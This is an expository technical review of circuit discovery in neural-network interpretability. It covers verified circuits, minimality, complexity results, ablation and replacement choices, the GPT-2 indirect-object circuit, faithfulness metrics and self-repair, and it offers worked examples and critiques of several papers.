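| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
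| Largest pixel change, ε | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Tolerance, δ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Circuit size, zero | 20.0 | 65.1 | 32.6 | 5.8 |
| Circuit size, mean | 19.2 | 64.1 | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| Circuit size, verified | 17.0 | 65.6 | 34.3 | 5.4 |
| Patching-robust, zero | 58.0% | 46.4% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| Patching-robust, mean | 55.7% | 33.3% | 40.5% | 63.3% |
| Patching-robust, verified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
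| Time, verified (s) | 715 | 5,409 | 2,907 | 176 |

Timeouts are a bigger problem here, because the percentages for zero and mean replacement leave out the 31% of CIFAR-10 cases and 12% of MNIST cases that timed out. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so there was little simplification to test.

On MNIST, the verified circuits are smaller than the others even though their test is stricter, probably because their replacement values come from images almost identical to x. If the neighbourhood shrank to x alone, the replacement values would equal the originals and a circuit with no components would pass. The verified circuits grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons as the permitted pixel change grew from 0.005 to 0.05. With a small neighbourhood, the discarded neurons still carry most of their information about the digit, so passing the test does not show that the digit can be recognised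 without them.

The same effect explains an odd result in the minimality experiments described below, in which Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness at once. In one case, the search removed every component, and they excluded the empty circuit from their results. With all components replaced, the circuit's output is the network's own output on the nearby image z′, so the empty circuit passes whenever the correct class's score varies by no more than δ across the two neighbourhoods.

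### Four meanings of "minimal"

A search that stops removing components has not necessarily found a small circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for a small circuit and illustrate them with the exclusive-or network introduced at the start. The network's output always equals x₂. Of its six parts, v₁ carries x₂, v₂ and v₃ carry x₁, v₄ and v₅ carry the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0.

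| Standard | Requirement for a sound circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sound circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ computes x₂ correctly because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing only v₂ leaves one copy of x₁, which makes the answer wrong. Removing any other single component also breaks the circuit, but the answer stays correct if v₂ and v₃ are removed together.

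The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, which it describes as having only one essential part. But removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network does show the difference between the two standards, since v₆ can be removed from it but v₁ can't.

Cancellation has the same effect in a ReLU network. The paper's proof uses three neurons,

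a = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(x),  c = x,  y = a − b + c,

with x between 0 and 1. The output always equals x. At x = 1, with discarded neurons set to 0, the possible circuits behave as follows.

| Neurons kept | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 |
| b, c | 0 |
| a, c | 2 |
| a, b | 0 |
| c | 1 |

Removing any one of the three neurons breaks the match, so a search that tries one removal at a time keeps all three, although c alone is enough. With m cancelling pairs instead of one, the search keeps 2m + 1 neurons when one would be enough.

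Like the duplicates with opposite outgoing weights described earlier, a and b can be removed together but not one at a time. The resulting circuit is sound, but someone reading it would mistakenly think a and b were part of the explanation.

### When adding a component breaks the match

In the ReLU example, the circuit containing only c is sound, but adding a makes it unsound. A test of soundness is monotonic if adding components to a sound circuit never makes it unsound.

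Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of the greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic. Suppose the search returned C, but some smaller circuit inside C was also sound. Then C has a component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tried to remove that component, the remaining circuit still contained the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity it was sound and the search would have removed the component. But the component is still in C, so no such smaller circuit exists.

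They then give conditions under which their own test is monotonic. The test must require both input robustness over a region Z and patching robustness over a region Z′ that contains Z. The activations that inputs in Z′ can produce must also be closed under concatenation. This means that if we combine some components' values from one input with the other components' values from another, some input in Z′ must produce exactly that combination.

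The proof is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose a circuit passes the test, and we add a component k to it. The larger circuit runs on z, so k now takes its value on z, while the components still discarded hold their values on z′. Closure guarantees that some input in Z′ gives k and the discarded components exactly these values, so the test of the smaller circuit already covered this case, and the error is at most δ.

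Suppose two neurons always have the same output, which is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. They violate closure because combining the first neuron's 0 from one input with the second neuron's 1 from another gives the pair (0, 1), which no input produces.

This violation can make the theorem's conclusion false, as well as its premise. The following argument is not in the paper but uses only its definitions. In the ReLU network above, suppose the circuit keeps only c, and the values of a and b are copied from any other input z′. The two copies are equal and cancel, so the output is x and the circuit passes the combined test with δ = 0. If a is added to the circuit, the output becomes x − z′ + x, which is 2 instead of 1 when x = 1 and z′ = 0. The larger circuit fails, so the combined test is not monotonic here. The greedy search again returns all three neurons, even though c alone passes.

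In deeper networks, closure is a much stronger condition. For any two inputs z and z′ in the region, it requires some input to produce both the whole first layer's values on z and a given second-layer neuron's value on z′. But the first layer's values determine the second-layer neuron's value, so the neuron must have the same value on z and z′. It is therefore constant over the region, as is every other neuron after the first layer. If the components span several layers, the theorem covers only regions in which the network's output never changes, where there is hardly any behaviour to explain. This consequence also follows from the definition but does not appear in the paper.

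The minimality experiments used the MNIST network, which has two hidden layers and an output layer. Hadad and colleagues let pixels vary by 0.01 for the inputs and by 0.012 for the replacement values, so Z′ contains Z, as required. They do not report checking for closure. By the argument above, closure would require the network's output to be constant throughout the larger neighbourhood, which is unlikely for a trained classifier. The claim that the circuits are subset-minimal therefore lacks support, but the proofs that the circuits match the network remain valid because they do not depend on closure.

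### Finding the smallest circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for the smallest. If the test is monotonic, a blocking set is any group of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Every sound circuit must then contain at least one member of every blocking set. For example, if the only blocking sets are {p}, {q, r} and any larger groups that contain one of these, the smallest sound circuits are {p, q} and {p, r}.

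The algorithm collects blocking sets, starting with single components, and computes the smallest group that includes at least one component from each set. This group's size is a lower bound on the size of any sound circuit. If the group also passes the test, it is a sound circuit and no sound circuit is smaller. For 34 neurons, there are 6,579 groups of up to three, so each image can require thousands of queries. The researchers tested 50 images, giving each query up to 30 seconds and running 14 queries in parallel.

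They report that no circuit was smaller than its bound and that some circuits from the greedy search met it exactly. This agreement is weak evidence that the bounds are right, because both methods can give wrong results when monotonicity fails. In the network with a, b and c, removing any one neuron breaks the match, so each neuron is a blocking set by itself. The algorithm therefore gives a lower bound of three neurons, and the greedy search keeps all three, although c alone passes the test.

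### How hard the search is in general

Better software may not remove these difficulties. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. Its results describe the worst case over all multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of ordinary neurons arranged in layers.

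Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. If the circuit has to match on every possible input, the problem moves to a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, and even checking a proposed circuit may require a search through all inputs.

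Both problems remain intractable even when the network has only a few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as we like in percentage terms. Efficient randomised methods face similar limits.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is comparatively easy. The components can be put in any order. Removing none of them preserves the match, and removing all of them presumably breaks it, so a binary search can find a point in the order where removing every earlier component preserves the match but removing the next one as well breaks it. For a network with 32,000 components, this takes about 15 tests.

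The result can be a poor explanation. In the exclusive-or network, if v₁ comes first in the order, the search tries to remove the first three parts, fails, tries to remove v₁ alone, and fails again. It correctly identifies v₁ as indispensable but returns all six parts.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to solve the harder problems, because it runs in polynomial time. They suggest this helps explain why circuits from such methods often contain unnecessary parts and fail outside the data used to find them. For NP-complete problems, they point to solvers for logical satisfiability, which often do well in practice despite poor worst-case performance. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find than the worst case implies, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

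Counting tests also leaves out how much computation each one takes. When the query covers a region, each test is a verification problem, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. In the largest network Hadad and colleagues tested, there were only 72 filters to choose from.

### Certifying the choice of circuit

A certificate can also apply to the procedure that chooses a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that swapping a few examples in the dataset can produce a very different circuit. Its method works with any discovery algorithm and scales to ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, because it needs no verifier.

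The method takes a set of images of one class and makes 1,000 random subsamples, deleting each image with probability 0.6. The discovery algorithm finds a circuit for each subsample, and each circuit counts as a vote on which channels (the outputs of convolution filters) to include. A channel enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that its probability of inclusion exceeds 95%.

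If one image in the dataset is replaced, the guarantee holds because a random subsample omits that image with probability 0.6, and the replacement then has no effect. A channel's probability of inclusion can therefore change by at most 0.4. If it was above 0.95, it stays above 0.55, so the channel is still included for most subsamples. With two replacements, a subsample omits both images with probability only 0.36, and the channel's probability of inclusion could fall to 0.31.

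The main experiments thus certify stability against one edit. The theorem as printed covers fewer than r edits, which would mean none when r = 1, but the bound cited in the proof includes r itself. A stable majority vote also does not guarantee a stable circuit. The paper claims that the certified circuit stays the same, but a channel with a probability of 0.55 after the edit would keep its majority and still be too low for inclusion, so a new run on the edited dataset could leave it out.

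Stability in this sense has no bearing on soundness, because neither the votes nor the theorem involves comparing the circuit's answers with the network's. An algorithm that picked the same wrong channels every time would receive a perfect certificate. In the experiments, the circuits' answers differed greatly from the network's. The table gives the accuracy of the full network and of certified circuits whose channels were chosen by relevance to the class, with all other channels set to zero. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

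| Test images | Full network | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the circuit's own class | 81% | 96% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 83% | 1% |
| ImageNet-A, the circuit's own class | 9% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues count these differences as successes because they want a circuit that isolates one class, and they take low accuracy on other classes as a sign that it does. But doing better than the network is an error in an explanation of the network, as it was for the in-context learning circuit that outperformed its model. On at least 85% of the ImageNet-A images, the circuit is right where the network is wrong. Its scores are also close to those of a trivial network that names the circuit's class for every image, which would score 100% on that class and 0% on all the others.

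## What to put in place of a discarded component

Anani and colleagues ran their certified circuits with every discarded channel set to zero. If they had used average activations instead, they would have tested a different simplified model, even though the circuit would have been the same. The usual argument for a circuit assumes that the replacement value is neutral. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing only the replacement value, and the scores of published circuits often changed a lot.

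### Zero, average, borrowed and optimised values

| Replacement | Value written in | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including any constant contribution | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over some reference inputs | Whatever varies between those inputs | Whatever they have in common |
| Resampled | The value on another input, drawn at random | The link to the current input | A realistic value, which carries information about the other input |
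| Paired | The value on an altered copy of the current input | Whatever the alteration changed | Everything the two copies share |
| Optimised | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | The link to the current input | Whatever constant suits the later components best |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways overwriting a component can hurt a network. Deletion removes information that later components needed, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or the new value may contradict what the other components carry and push later activations into states that no training input produced.

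Replacing a component's output with zero carries a high risk of spoofing in a transformer, where every component adds its output to a shared running sum. Later components were trained with the usual contributions already in that sum. Wang and colleagues suggest that these later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a kind of bias, and report that zero ablation gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to perform well.

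An average can also be an abnormal value. Take two small networks, each with a component a that we want to test:

- Network 1 outputs ReLU(a + b − 10), where a is always 10 and b is either 1 or 3.
- Network 2 outputs |a|, which two ReLU neurons can compute, where a is −1 or 1 equally often.

| Replacement for a | Output of network 1 | Output of network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | b | 1 |
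| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | b | 0 |
| Resampled | b | 1 |
| Optimised | b | 1 |

In network 1, a looks essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under mean ablation. In network 2, a looks essential under mean ablation because its average is 0, a value it never takes. Resampling shows that the output is the same for both of a's values. In both networks, a passes no information about the input to the output, so we can replace it with a suitable constant without any error.

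Resampling adds error of its own when the output does depend on the component. Suppose the output equals the component a, which is 0 or 2 equally often. Replacing a with its mean, 1, always gives a squared error of 1. A resampled value is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, so the average squared error is 2. Whenever the output is an affine function of the component, resampling gives twice the average squared error that using the mean does. Both methods remove the same information about the current input, and the extra error comes from the information that resampling brings in from another input.

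### The best constant

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by the damage that the least damaging replacement causes. If two replacements both remove all information about the input and one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the difference. They therefore search for the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on average, to the original model's.

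No other uninformative replacement does better than the constant a*. Let g(a) be the average loss over inputs when the component is fixed at a, so that a* minimizes g. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than g(a*). This argument covers zero, mean and resampled values, but not paired values, because these still depend on the current input.

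One study compared the methods on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By the study's reasoning, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component. The best constant also gave the component ranking closest to that of paired replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

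Optimising the constant brings a different risk, because it can hold information about the dataset even when it holds none about the current input. Suppose a component computes the whole answer to a yes-or-no question, and the answer is "yes" in 90% of the examples. If a constant that always produces "yes" replaces the component, the model still agrees with the original 90% of the time, so the component seems to matter little. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate spoofing, since every available value may convey something to the rest of the model.

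Researchers have since built optimised replacements into a standard test of circuit discovery. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a procedure that starts each component's replacement value at the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The procedure optimises each constant separately but uses them all together during circuit discovery. A constant that is best while the rest of the network is intact may be poor once many other components have changed, so the procedure also assumes that what holds for removing one component holds for removing many together. *MIB* gives the training target as language-modelling loss on the task's dataset. If this rewards the correct next word rather than the model's own prediction, the constants may make the simplified model better at the task than the original, which is an error in an explanation.

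### The indirect-object circuit and its three scores

In 2022, Wang and colleagues chose a task that became the most studied example in this field. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the difference averaged 3.56.

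"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the computation backwards from the output by replacing a head's contribution along chosen routes only and measuring how the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" changes. According to the paper, duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Induction heads and previous-token heads supply another signal about the repetition. Negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to, and backup heads take over the copying if the name movers are ablated.

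The researchers left all the blocks of neurons in place, so the 26 heads do not perform the task alone. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to perform the task.

Wang and colleagues replaced each discarded head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They computed a separate average for each template and word position. These averages keep information about the grammar and that a name should come next, but not that a name occurred twice. Averages over the original sentences would have kept that information too, since every original sentence repeats a name.

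Let F(C) be the average difference between the two names' logits when only circuit C is intact, and let M be the whole model. The researchers set three criteria, in which C∖K means C with the group of components K also ablated:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every group K inside C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there should be a group K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

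The completeness criterion checks whether a circuit includes the model's redundant components. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one chain is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete. Removing that chain from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still answers correctly through the other chain. A circuit with both chains is complete. It also meets the minimality criterion, because each component becomes necessary once the other chain is removed.

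The 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's average difference of 3.56, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by as little as 1% of the original difference. Completeness was harder to establish. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads revealed no large gaps, but a search for damaging groups found one with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's average difference.

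Random removals were enough to show that a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was incomplete, although its faithfulness gap was only 0.1 and it would be the better explanation on that score alone. The omitted heads influence the output in opposite directions, so the effects of leaving them out can cancel in the average.

Later studies often rescale the scores. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

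faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the average logit difference and ∅ means that every component in the graph is ablated. Their completeness score puts the model without the circuit in place of C, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B came close to both under mean ablation.

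The rescaled faithfulness score depends on the replacement value through both the circuit's score and the fully ablated model's score. For example, if the full model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 50%. If another replacement value lowers the fully ablated model's score to −4 and leaves the circuit's at 2, faithfulness rises to 75%, although the circuit's score is no closer to the full model's.

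### The same circuits under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in an ablation test:

1. How finely to divide the model.
2. Whether to overwrite a component's whole output, a single connection or a complete path.
3. Which replacement value to use.
4. Whether to treat each word position separately.
5. Whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one.
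6. Whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by overwriting whole heads, which leaves every connection between two retained heads intact, including those the explanation omits. Miller and colleagues ran the version of the test that best fits the published explanation, cutting all the omitted connections at the specified word positions. The median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

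Other changes affected the score too. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, but the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were overwritten. Ablating at every word position also lowered the score. Scores were higher when the names in a sentence followed the order BABA rather than ABBA, and they rose as more sentences went into the averages.

The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5 = 80%, but the separate percentages are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real prompts, the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 points,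 and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore made large errors on individual prompts despite an average near 87%.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. It did much better with averages than with resampled values when they cut connections, and its score dropped when they ablated at specific word positions. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Ablating the whole model with averages reduced it to guessing, at about 33%. Resampling used values from an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards that sport, and both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. This is evidence of spoofing, because a model that lacked the information would still be right a third of the time. The study that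 described this circuit aimed to locate where recall happens and did not claim a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute it.

Disagreements about which circuit is correct can also disappear once everyone uses the same replacement. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into network weights. The program computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. This connection can be discarded under resampling, which preserves the position information, but must be kept under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they tested search algorithms that rely on resampling, and the algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit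 as the correct answer and adapted all the algorithms to ablate connections, every algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

The replacement value therefore helps define what is being tested. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output some name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose which name. Either aim can be reasonable, but a score for one does not support a claim about the other. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating circuits, reports results for several ablation methods and tests whether a score holds across paraphrases and different alterations of the prompt.

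### Comparing circuits with chance

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may or may not contradict. Three tests describe an ideal circuit:

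- Equivalence. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. A circuit passes if the data do not contradict this.
- Independence. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the original's. A circuit again passes if the data do not contradict this.
- Minimality. The null hypothesis for each connection is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant connection does, at least 90% of the time. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those. A circuit fails if the data contradict the null hypothesis for any of its connections.

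Two further tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is closer to the model than at least 90% of the random circuits are, and the partial-necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. In these tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit does not stand out from random circuits, so it passes if the data contradict that hypothesis.

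They applied the tests to two Tracr programs and four circuits from trained models. The induction circuit completes a repeated sequence, for example by continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The greater-than circuit picks a later year.

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Python docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Outputs identical | 3% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
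| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Removal worse than that of random circuits outside it | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal worse than that of random circuits from the whole model | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from irrelevant ones.

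The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the inputs and 5 below it on the rest passes. A perfectly sound circuit never scores higher than the model, so it would fail the test as written. Shi and colleagues avoid this for the Tracr circuits by passing them because their outputs are identical to the model's. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

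In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found every head in their circuit necessary, but they tested necessity differently. They could ablate other components first, so a backup head counted as necessary if it mattered once the main heads were gone. Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head may have no effect.

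The circuits were still far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random circuit of that size can easily miss a connection that the task needs.

Shi and colleagues found that, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing activations with values from altered prompts did less damage when applied to the whole model than when applied only to the circuit. This difference disappeared when the activations were set to zero instead. Replacing every activation with its value from an altered prompt gives the model's normal output on that prompt. Replacing only the circuit's activations mixes values from two prompts, and the conflict between them may add to the damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing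 a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Resampling inside the circuit

These tests can't confirm what any component represents. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, can at least show that a description of a component is wrong. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats each explanation as a claim about which activations we can resample without changing the network's behaviour.

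Suppose a circuit's only component is h = x mod 4, the remainder when x is divided by 4, and the output equals h. Suppose also that, according to an explanation, h records only whether x is even. An ordinary ablation test overwrites everything except h, and the output stays the same. Causal scrubbing also replaces h with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For x = 4, that input could be 6, which is also even. The output then changes from 0 to 2, so the explanation of h is wrong even though the circuit contains the right component.

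The full method separates every path from input to output, so a component that feeds two later ones can receive a different replacement on each path. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. The test also does not penalise an explanation for being too detailed. If an explanation treats no two inputs as equivalent, the test replaces every retained value with itself and provides no evidence about the explanation.

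*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, uses mean ablation rather than full causal scrubbing. Its researchers tried just one of causal scrubbing's conditions and found it much harder to satisfy. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so a circuit that still performs well is unlikely to do so because of them. They also checked that ablating the parts they called relevant destroyed performance. The argument is plausible for task performance, but agreement with the model is a stricter standard, because a disturbance that improves the circuit's answers also makes them differ from the model's. The paper says that its circuits are by no means maximally faithful and names full causal scrubbing as a goal for later work.

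### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports a claim about one circuit's average behavior, with one set of replacement values, on inputs like those in the sample. For the indirect-object circuit, that average was a logit difference of 3.10. A circuit could reach the same average with a difference of 4 on 90% of prompts and −5 on the other 10%, where it would choose the wrong name. The average alone can't rule this out, but counting how often the circuit's answer matches the full model's would reveal it.

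A high score also doesn't show that the discarded components do nothing. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust. They add that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once.

The higher of two faithfulness scores also does not reliably identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 circuits, and tested how well they reproduced behaviour on prompts that the search had not used. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, the worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring circuit could therefore discard a better one that the search had already found.

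Scores can also change with the wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on ABBA sentences scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on BABA sentences. Both scores are so low that they may reflect the search method more than how GPT-2 handles the two orders.

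A prediction about new sentences provides some of the better evidence for the indirect-object explanation. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating the right name as well should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original sentences does not cover. The result supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repeated names, but the researchers say they do not fully understand how the circuit handles these sentences.

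## Components that back each other up

The usual argument for a circuit fails when two components can each compensate for the loss of the other. Removing either one alone seems harmless because the other remains, so a researcher discards both and loses the behaviour.

### Two harmless removals that do damage together

The smallest example has two components and the output

y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1.

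If we ablate a by setting it to 0, the output is max(0, 1) = 1, as before. Ablating b alone also changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the output to 0. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1.

An interaction term measures this gap. Let L(A) be the fall in output when we ablate every component in a set A. For a pair,

I(a, b) = L(a, b) − L(a) − L(b) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

For a larger set T, we subtract whatever the smaller sets inside it already account for. The general formula does this by inclusion and exclusion, adding and subtracting the effects of all the subsets A of T:

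I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) L(A),

where |T| is the number of components in T. For three components, this is L(a, b, c) − L(a, b) − L(a, c) − L(b, c) + L(a) + L(b) + L(c). A single component's term is just its own effect. It follows from the definition that the joint effect of any set is the sum of the terms for all its nonempty subsets. Adding up single removals therefore gives the right total only if the remaining terms sum to zero.

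Testing components individually and in pairs may not be enough. If y = max(a, b, c) and all three are 1, removing any one or two of them leaves y unchanged, but removing all three lowers it to 0, so the whole loss is in the three-way term. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even testing every triple could miss some backups, because a model could have more than two spare copies of something.

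The damage also depends on the search method. A researcher who ranks components by their effects in the intact network would discard both a and b. ACDC instead tests each removal on the already pruned network, so it would discard a and then keep b.

### From backup heads to self-repair in general

The first known example of self-repair was the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation after removing whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

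Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect systematically, ablating single heads on the kind of general text that models train on. They start from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next word without passing through later components. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

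self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

For example, if ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. For the same head, self-repair could be much smaller than the lost direct effect or larger than it. When it was larger, ablating the head improved the prediction.

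Some self-repair involves no other component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its running sum by a number S that is proportional to the sum's size. Removing a head often makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head with nothing downstream except this step:

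change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. According to the paper, rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of neurons, which differ between prompts and normally erase some of what earlier components write.

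### Why single-component scores miss a dormant backup

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the effects of removing heads separately understate the effect of removing them together in the indirect-object task. They set groups of heads in GPT-2 small to zero and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of the right name fell. The intact model's margin on their prompts was 2.57.

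| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If we treat each group as one component, the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint damage. About half of the original margin remains with all 11 heads removed, so the model has other ways of choosing the name.

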